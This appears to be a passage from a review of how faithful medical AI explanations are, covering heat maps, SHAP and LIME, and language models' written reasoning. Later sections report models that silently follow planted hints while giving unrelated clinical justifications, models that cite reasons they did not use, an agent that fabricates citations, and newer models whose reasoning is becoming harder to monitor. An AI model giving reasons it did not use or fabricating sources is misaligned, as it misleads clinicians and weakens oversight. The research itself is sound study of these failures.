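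1. For each grid, calculate how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average over the grid is its weight.
2. Multiply every grid by its weight and add up the results, square by square.
3. Set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the 10-by-10 result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

Each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map cannot trace the edge of a small lesion. The third step removes whatever counted against pneumonia, so a doctor can't see what lowered the score. Each square's value also depends on parts of the picture outside that square, so a red patch over the lower lung may partly reflect something beside it.

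For a network of this design, the totals after the second step add up exactly to the pneumonia score, apart from a constant. The map is faithful to the score in this sense, but Chapagai and colleagues point out that it only rearranges evidence the score already sums up. If the network wrongly counts a harmless shadow as evidence of pneumonia, the map will highlight the shadow.

### How LIME and SHAP score features

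LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on each copy, and finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the black box's outputs. Copies closer to the original record count more in the fit, and the weights in the sum become the feature scores. For an image, LIME blacks out random patches instead. Lopes and colleagues warn that the results can be unstable because they depend on which alterations LIME makes.

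SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a black box estimates the risk of sepsis from low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

| Findings | Risk of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

A patient with both findings has a risk 50 points above the baseline of 10%. To divide the 50 points, SHAP adds the findings one at a time in every possible order. High lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 20. Low blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30, and the two scores add up to 50.

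The general formula for the score of finding i, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of findings that leaves out i. There are n findings in total and |S| in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it receives the patient's own values for the findings in S and baseline values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the findings in S come before i. With two findings, each fraction is ½. With 20 findings, there are more than a million combinations to run, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them.

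If a screen shows "high lactate: +20 points" for a patient whose predicted risk is 60%, the doctor may conclude that her risk would be 40% without the high lactate. The model would actually predict 30%. The 20 points are correctly calculated, but they average the effect of high lactate with and without low blood pressure. This patient has low blood pressure, in which case high lactate adds 30 points.

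The scores also depend on the baseline, which developers usually take from a group of reference patients. The choice of group can change which finding ranks first. In the next table, none of the reference patients has high lactate.

| Reference patients | Their average risk | Score for high lactate | Score for low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has low blood pressure | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| Half have low blood pressure | 20% | 25 | 15 |
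| All have low blood pressure | 30% | 30 | 0 |

The patient and the model are the same in every row. In the last row, her blood pressure scores zero, although her risk would fall from 60% to 20% if it were normal. The zero means only that her blood pressure is the same as the reference patients'. Two hospitals could therefore show doctors different top reasons for the same patient if one draws its baseline from intensive care, where low blood pressure is common, and the other from the emergency department.

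### Disagreement between methods on the same case

LIME can give a third answer for the same patient. If it is fitted only to her own record and the two copies with one finding removed, the weights are 30 points for lactate and 40 for blood pressure. These weights correctly predict how the model's output would change if either finding alone were removed, but if both were removed, they would predict an impossible risk of −10%. The first set of SHAP scores correctly predicts the effect of removing both findings, but not the effect of removing only one.

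Both programs worked as designed, but the two findings reinforce each other in this model, and one number per finding cannot describe that. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features together can avoid this problem. In the sepsis example, a score of 50 points for the pair would be correct, although the doctor would learn less from it.

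The methods conflict in similar ways on real X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method concentrated its scores on the chest and compared the methods on the same cases. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlation with them was only 0.06 to 0.45. For a second network of a different type, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well and Grad-CAM matched neither. These figures may understate the disagreement, because two maps can be equally concentrated on the chest but highlight opposite lungs.

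Hospitals have no settled ranking of these methods to help them decide which to trust. Researchers often test a map by covering the areas it marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applied this test to a network that reads breast MRI scans and found that the ranking of the methods depended strongly on the details of the test.

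Single figures for a method's faithfulness therefore need careful interpretation. Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, reviewed 67 imaging studies and defined fidelity as the correlation between a method's scores and the change in output when software covers the scored regions. One passage gives 30–40% for both LIME and SHAP, but the abstract gives 0.81 for LIME and 0.38 for SHAP. Because the LIME figures conflict, the review cannot support either one. A correlation of 0.38 also does not mean that 38% of explanations are right.

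### Scrambling the network

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when researchers erase that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method gave the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

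Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which score each pixel by how much a slight change in it would move the output. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps from a scrambled network as from a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had scrambled several layers, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so a person judging by eye could have accepted the map.

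These experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scrambled networks that detect collapsed lungs or pneumonia on chest X-rays, and some of their findings differed from those of the earlier experiments.

| Method | Everyday images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Collapsed lung (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
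|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

The pass marks differed, which may explain some of the changes. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. The task also affects whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, with one network trained to recognise the first object and another the second. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks.

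Scrambling a network's weights can show that an explanation method is unsuitable for a particular task, but passing this test is little evidence that the method reports what the model did. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would also pass, because the pattern would change when the weights did.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' marks

Many studies judge heat maps by whether they highlight the area that a radiologist would mark. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods this way. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.40. The researchers also averaged the outlines from earlier patients and used the resulting shape for every patient. This average shape scored 0.14, and only XRAI did significantly better. XRAI was also the only method to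 beat the average shape for pneumonia, but it failed the scrambling test on both tasks. So the maps that best matched the radiologists' marks were among those that depended least on what the network had learned.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists marked the true location of each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its heat maps overlapped the true area 26.6% less than the benchmark radiologists' marks did, and the maps' hottest point fell inside that area 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For two findings, including collapsed lung tissue, it overlapped the true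 area better than the benchmark radiologists did.

The network detected tubes and other medical devices very well, scoring 0.97 where 0.5 is chance, but the hottest point of the heat map landed on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain why nobody can tell what went wrong. The network may have relied on something other than the device, which the map showed correctly, or it may have used the device and the map was wrong. Comparing the map with radiologists' marks gives the same poor result in both cases.

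A close match between a heat map and radiologists' marks is also ambiguous, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each map, then moved it to a random place, to the centre of the image or slightly to one side. For an enlarged heart, a box in the same place on every image matched the radiologists' marks every time under the loosest standard. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on two to four of seven findings in one collection of X-rays and on two of eight in another. Radiologists beat them on four to seven.

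Qiu also combined a network's own map with one from a second network trained without diagnoses. In an exploratory analysis, the combined map located findings better than the ordinary maps, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and watched the network's output. A developer who chooses the map that radiologists like best could therefore choose a less faithful one.

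Recent results for heat maps on CT and MRI vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the map's hottest point was on the tumour in 91% of tests on 912 lung images. The first paper argues for a rival method, and finding the right slice in a whole scan may be a harder task. The second result is encouraging for locating tumours, but it does not show why the network called them cancer.

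Hospitals that want to locate findings have better options than heat maps. Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained to mark the finding itself. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that, like BagNet, works patch by patch. The network scored 0.907 at detecting ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

### Heat maps as a warning of wrong answers

A doctor reading one X-ray has a narrower question, whether the model's answer for that X-ray is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help answer it when a model is used at a new hospital. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran them on 25,554 others from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors for heat maps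 to help detect.

For the network with the more informative heat maps, the maps for false alarms did not highlight areas outside the chest more often than the maps for correct flags, though they should have if heat maps expose errors. Both sets of maps were about 1.6 times as concentrated on the chest as an even spread of colour would be. The table compares how well this concentration and the network's own confidence separated correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

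| Hospital | Heat map concentrated on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

In Hanoi, the heat maps gave some indication of which flags were wrong, but a warning system developed at the training hospital could not use it. At the training hospital, among flags of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi flags with such maps were more likely to be right. A system that learned at the training hospital how to combine confidence with heat maps therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Discarding the less confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while discarding the half with the least concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

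The study used one crude summary of each map, and no radiologists took part. A radiologist might notice a map that highlights a rib when the network predicts fluid, but the summary would miss this. Still, the result counts against the common idea that a map centred on the lungs is a reason for confidence, since a network that wrongly predicts pneumonia usually bases that prediction on evidence in the lungs too.

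### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined the mistake that the "+20 points" for lactate invites, which is to read a score as a forecast of what the model would do if the feature changed. Their theorem applies to every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for the baseline.
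- Linearity: if the model simply adds separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient's values and another way further away. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

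Suppose a model predicts risk from lactate alone. It predicts a risk of 10% at the baseline level of 1 and 30% at the patient's level of 4, so completeness requires lactate's score to be 20 percentage points. The score is the same whether the predicted risk is still rising at 4 or has peaked at 3 and is falling, so the doctor cannot tell from it whether a slightly lower lactate would reduce or increase the predicted risk.

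The theorem states this for any number of inputs. Suppose a user tries to tell from the scores which of two behaviours a model shows near the patient, such as rising or falling. Then, whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the first when it is present. Each is the lowest value across all the models she might face. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

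This rules out a general guarantee, but the scores may still be accurate for a particular hospital's model, and they are exactly right for a model that is a plain weighted sum. The theorem also does not cover LIME or plain gradients. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method was reliably better than chance on images. None of the datasets contained patient records, so the size of the problem in clinical models is still uncertain.

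Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. For one feature, n runs at random values within the range of interest detect a real dependence with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. In this formula ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the size of the change in the feature, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 30 runs give a 96% chance. The cost climbs steeply when many features change together, and checking ten pixels at once could take about 20,000 runs. For the two findings in the sepsis example, the doctor needs only the four risks in the first table.

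### Unknown cues and unequal groups

The researchers who found COVID-19 networks relying on letters on X-rays could see the letters and test them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help when nobody knows which cue to look for. They added artificial cues to training images so they would know which models relied on them, then tried three types of explanation, including heat maps. The explanations were ineffective at revealing cues the user did not already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also pointed to a cue the model did not use, which could lead an auditor to spend time on a fault that does not exist.

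Singh and colleagues add that people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's real basis.

An explanation method may also be less faithful for some patients than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) examined methods that explain a black box by imitating it with a simpler model, including LIME and SHAP. Using data from healthcare, finance, college admissions and criminal justice, they found that the simpler model matched the black box significantly better for some groups of people than for others. Training the simpler model to do well on its worst group narrowed the gap in some settings but not all.

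A good average can hide such a gap. Suppose one group makes up 90% of a hospital's patients. If an imitation agrees with the black box for 97% of that group and 77% of everyone else, the overall figure is 95%. Missing tests could also create gaps. Kamalov found that explanations credited tests whose results the model had never received, so patients who undergo fewer tests might get more false reasons.

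### Uses that survive and tests still needed

Developers can use heat maps to look for faults, as the COVID-19 researchers did, but finding none does not show that the model is sound. SHAP scores can describe how a patient's prediction differs from the average for a reference group, if the screen names the group and does not present the scores as the effects of treatment or of changing a feature. A short list of factors shown with an alert can remind a nurse to recheck a reading that someone may have mistyped. A wrong list does little harm in this case, as long as the nurse does not take a correct reading as proof that the alert is right.

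The evidence does not support showing a doctor a heat map as confirmation of a single diagnosis. The network's confidence is a better warning, although a modest one. A doctor who wants to know how much the lactate result matters would do better to change it on the screen and see how the model's answer changes, as Babic and colleagues suggest, although this would still describe the model rather than the patient.

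Feature scores for hospital records most need further testing, since most tests of medical AI explanations so far have used images. A developer could do much of this testing with records from several thousand past cases. The developer would change each top-ranked factor to another realistic value, run the model again, and count how often the output moved in the direction and by roughly the amount the score suggested. Publishing the results separately by age, sex, ethnicity and number of missing test results would show which patients get the worst explanations.

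The most informative test of heat maps would be to plant cues in medical images and ask auditors to find them without a hint. Some of the models should have no planted cue, so that a method scores worse if it leads auditors to report a cue that isn't there. A hospital would then have to repeat the test on images from its own patients, because the link between heat maps and errors reversed between the NIH and Hanoi data.

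## Whether written explanations from language models report what the model did

A SHAP score can mislead a doctor, but anyone who can run the model can check the score by recomputing it from a published formula. No such formula connects a language model's written reasons to its answer. If a doctor asks the model why it gave a blood clot in the lung as the likely diagnosis, it produces the reasons the same way it produced the diagnosis, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The reasons may describe what led to the diagnosis, or they may only be the ones a textbook would give for it.

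### One system for the answer and the reasons

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. Reasons written after a diagnosis therefore cannot have produced it. Reasons written before the diagnosis may influence it. They may also have no effect, because the network's internal calculations can already favour one answer before the first reason appears, and a reader cannot tell from the text which happened.

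Clinicians may not see the original chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and some Anthropic models showed none by default. The text on a doctor's screen may therefore be a summary, or a short rationale that the model wrote after longer reasoning the doctor doesn't see. Either could leave out whatever decided the answer.

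Researchers mostly test a model's written explanations in two ways. They add something that sways the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, or they remove something the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes.

### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues made the first kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models several sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern.

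Those models are obsolete, and this weakness may have faded. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three leading models from 2025, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When B was the correct answer to every sample question, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

The effect was much larger when Afolabi and colleagues added an open hint to each question, a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

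| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A program searched the written explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler mentions. Claude was no more accurate when it mentioned the hint, since it chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time either way.

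Two of the models gave medical reasons for an answer that had come from the hint. This is a more serious failure than following the hint, which is not very surprising because a user who writes "the correct answer is B" usually knows. In a clinic, the hint might be a referral letter that says "probable heart failure". If a doctor pastes in the letter and the model agrees, citing swollen ankles and breathlessness, she may count this as a second opinion, although the model has only repeated the letter's diagnosis. The sepsis score that rose after her own antibiotic order posed the same problem.

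Other tests had similar results. Afolabi and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, that used seven kinds of hint in medical questions. No model combined high accuracy with both resisting misleading hints and acknowledging them. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that Arcuschin and colleagues also found after-the-fact rationalisation in 2025, using ordinary questions with no planted bias. The rates varied widely between models.

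A hint test covers only the influences that researchers think to plant. Even if a model's explanations always mention a colleague's suggestion when it changed the answer, they might still leave out the effect of a patient's age or ethnicity.

### Removing a cited finding

In the second kind of test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. They then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and reran the model. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

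Afolabi and colleagues removed evidence from the question, and the model then wrote new reasoning, although they call this removing reasoning steps. The test therefore shows whether the answer needed that piece of evidence, but not whether the sentence in the original rationale affected the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues add that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and treat this as a sign of unfaithful reasons. This claim compares rates, but ChatGPT-5 had answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly. Removals corrected its wrong answers 31% of the time and made its right answers wrong 5% of the time, equivalent to about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 made wrong. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and the other two models also became less accurate.

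Their printed example shows another difficulty. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusually large bubbles inside his white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited immune disease. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Removing the phrase took away almost no information, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence about the model.

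Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a larger test of this kind in September 2026, with six models and 150 questions from the same collection. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question and asked again. The score for an answer is

number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ number of cited concepts

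On average, 23.3% of the cited concepts made a difference by themselves. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then cite plausible clinical reasons.

### The newborn with one great vessel

One of their examples is a question about a baby girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart instead of two. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to identify the most likely further finding. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium in the blood. Its stated reasoning was that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, in which a missing piece of chromosome 22 can affect the face, the heart and the glands that make this hormone.

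| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | Not used |
| Heart defect | Changed to a blocked bowel | Used |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Used |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Used |

The score is three out of five, or 60%. Bolla and colleagues call the two unused concepts post-hoc rationalisations.

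This verdict does not follow for the facial features. After the researchers removed the jaw and palate details, the question still included the heart defect, which may have been enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome. The last two verdicts are also doubtful. DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function are the model's conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

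The researchers also had the question reworded three times, and one version changed the model's answer to a different chromosome disorder. That version described the jaw and palate only as "distinct facial features". Describing these features vaguely therefore changed the answer, even though deleting them had not. Neither result is good evidence of what the model relied on for its original answer.

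### Answers with more than one sufficient reason

Removing one finding at a time can miss reasons the model used. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least three of five typical findings. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stands and the score is 0%, even though the model used every finding it cited. If a patient has exactly three, removing any one changes the diagnosis and the score is 100%, although the model works the same way for both patients. SHAP would give each of the first patient's findings a fifth of the credit, because it also considers what happens when several are missing.

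Jiang and colleagues criticize Afolabi's test because it cannot distinguish an unnecessary finding from one that repeats what other findings show. Afolabi and colleagues call their own result a lower bound, and Bolla and colleagues list leftover clues among their study's limitations.

Overlapping clues could also explain why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones. An easy case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one doesn't change the answer, while a wrong answer is often a close call that any change might alter. Bolla and colleagues found that scores rose with difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 4% on easy questions and 38% on hard ones. They suspect that the models took shortcuts on the easy questions, and they may be right, but a model that soundly combined several clues would produce the same pattern.

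Unstable answers shift the score in the opposite direction, because a removal can appear to matter when any edit would have changed the answer. The study's figures give a rough idea of how often this happens.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
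| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For MedGemma and DeepSeek, removing a cited concept changed the answer more than twice as often as rewording the question did, so the cited concepts probably affected the answers. For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording did. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question and may lose details, as it did for the newborn. Still, it shows that 23% is not a reliable estimate of the share of cited reasons that are genuine, and the true share could be higher or lower.

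Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. The warning is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak, because even when a single model answered the same question ten times, its lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, perhaps because "cleft palate" and "facial abnormality" count as different. This measure of overlap would be low even for models that reasoned identically.

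The six models are also small or dated by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and OpenBioLLM has 8 billion parameters and answered barely half the questions correctly. A hospital could not infer from these models how a current system would perform.

### Language models that describe another model's scores

Some products make predictions with a separate model and use a language model only to put the prediction model's feature scores into words. Researchers can check these descriptions more directly because they can rerun the prediction model and see whether each statement about it is true.

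Kamalov examined 51,200 reports about people with mild memory problems who might develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Three small open models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger commercial model, wrote the reports. When the instructions did not name a missing test, the small models mentioned that it was missing in 48% of cases, compared with 88% when the instructions named it. Naming the missing tests also made these models about twenty times less likely to cite one as evidence.

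It did not help with a statement clinicians would find especially useful: whether getting the missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov had hidden real test results, then restored them to check whether each statement was correct.

| Instructions to the language model | Small open models correct | Claude Sonnet 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 39% | 17% |
| Write a report that names the missing tests | 27% | 6% |
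| Fill in a fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Fill in the template, then correct statements that fail a check | 69% | 99.9% |

Tossing a coin would have beaten every figure in the first two rows. The small models wrote that a missing test would change the prediction in 71% of their statements on the subject, but restoring the result shifted the risk by at least 10 percentage points in only 26% of cases. The scores they received could not show whether a missing test would matter, so the models generated plausible answers.

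The check in the last row worked because Kamalov had the hidden results. A clinic does not have the result of a scan that has not been done, but it could run the prediction model on a range of plausible results and report how much the predicted risk changes. Otherwise, it is safest to leave such statements out.

Kamalov's automatic checks also missed many errors. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 reports by the small models contained at least one statement that reversed a factor's effect or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. The checks had flagged none of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no such errors, with two among 4,228 statements about the direction of an effect. Other language models counted the errors, although they agreed well with the physician-confirmed reports.

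Even a perfect description of the scores repeats their errors. The more credit the scores gave to tests that nobody had done, the more often the small models cited those tests as evidence. A better language model can fix errors in the description but not in the scores.

### Written reasoning in the newest models

Findings from outside medicine suggest that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the most capable models do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that several of the properties behind this advantage are weakening. In the technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,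 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra did not need to write down any steps to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, describes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of its Sol model. A model that can solve such problems without writing out steps probably does not need them to answer an ordinary diagnostic question, so the steps it writes may have little to do with the answer.

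Training could make a model's written explanations even less informative. If the developers of a medical system reward explanations that clinicians approve of, the model may learn to write more acceptable ones without changing how it reaches its answers.

### Citing sources in place of reasons

Many medical products now link their answers to guidelines, trials or entries in the patient's record. Without knowing anything about the model, a doctor can check whether a cited source exists, supports the statement and applies to her patient. But she can't tell from these checks whether the source influenced the answer, because the system may have generated its recommendation first and searched for support afterwards.

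For many decisions, it hardly matters whether the explanation reports what the model did, because a doctor or patient usually needs a medical justification. If the system advises a blood thinner and links to a trial in similar patients, the trial is a good reason for the drug however the system arrived at its advice. But if an error in a patient's record gave him a low transplant ranking, a link to a sound guideline would not help him find the error.

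Citations also have to be genuine, and accuracy tests do not ensure that they are. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that gathers evidence before it answers. During training, its developers rewarded it for correct answers and for staying faithful to the evidence. Without the faithfulness rewards, the fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 28.5%, while accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.8%.

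An explanation can cite a real source and still mislead in ways a quick check won't reveal. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which language models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. A scan report that says "possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia" in the summary, with a correct link to the report. A cited record can also be out of date. If a patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy from 2015 that a specialist ruled out in 2022, a system could accurately cite the 2015 entry and give dangerous advice about a later infection. Jiang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether models recognise when a later record replaces an earlier one.

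Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because no link points to what is missing. For almost any common treatment, a search will find some study in its favour. If a system cites three favourable trials and leaves out a larger unfavourable one, the three citations will still pass every check the doctor makes. To test for omissions, experts must list in advance what a good answer must include. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians found clear differences in accuracy between three models' answers, while ten laypeople rated the answers about equally, which suggests that patients could not do the checking themselves.

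Citations are therefore a good substitute for a rationale when the doctor needs evidence for a treatment and has time to read it, but not when she needs to know what influenced the system's answer, for example to judge whether its opinion is independent of her own.

### A test for current clinical systems

Jiang and colleagues, writing shortly after Bolla's study, identified only Afolabi's study as a direct clinical test of faithfulness. They found no clinical work that intervened on a model's internal calculations or tested free-text answers based on years of notes. Hospitals use language models mainly on such notes, so results from multiple-choice questions may not apply to hospital use.

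A better test would use a system exactly as a hospital does, including its search tools and any summary of its reasoning. Researchers would collect several hundred past cases, ask the system for a diagnosis and its reasons, and then run altered versions of each case several times.

| Change to the record | Result if the reasons are faithful |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing any facts | The answer rarely changes |
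| Make one cited finding normal | The answer changes more often, or becomes less certain |
| Make one uncited finding normal | The answer changes no more often than after rewording |
| Make all the cited findings normal together | The answer usually changes |
| Add a colleague's wrong diagnosis | The answer stays the same, or the reasons mention the colleague |

Both medical studies lack the comparison in the second and third rows. Suppose changing a cited finding alters the answer 25% of the time. If changing an uncited finding alters it 24% of the time, a doctor learns almost nothing from the list of reasons about what mattered. If the figure for uncited findings is 3%, the list is informative, although most of the cited findings were not decisive by themselves. The fourth row deals with overlapping clues. Replacing a finding with a normal result is more realistic than blacking it out,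 since real charts rarely contain blacked-out phrases.

Tests that edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes treat the model as a black box, which limits what they can prove. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) explains how the results can mislead in both directions. If the answer changes, the model may only be reacting to a text that no longer makes sense. If the answer stays the same, the information may have reached it by another route inside the network. The paper proposes changing the network's internal state instead. For example, if a written step says that a patient's potassium is high, researchers would replace the internal values for that step with values from a run in which potassium was low. They would count the step as used only if the answer changed to the one that low potassium implies.

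In a comparison of two models, the more capable one relied on its stated steps more consistently, while the weaker one's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks grew harder. More capable models may therefore use the steps they write even though they can do more without writing. Only experiments on the clinical systems themselves can show whether those systems mostly rely on their written steps. For commercial models, the company must run these experiments or give outside researchers access to the network. Someone would also have to repeat the experiments whenever the company replaced the underlying model, because the new version might reach the same answers differently while giving the same reasons.

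## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

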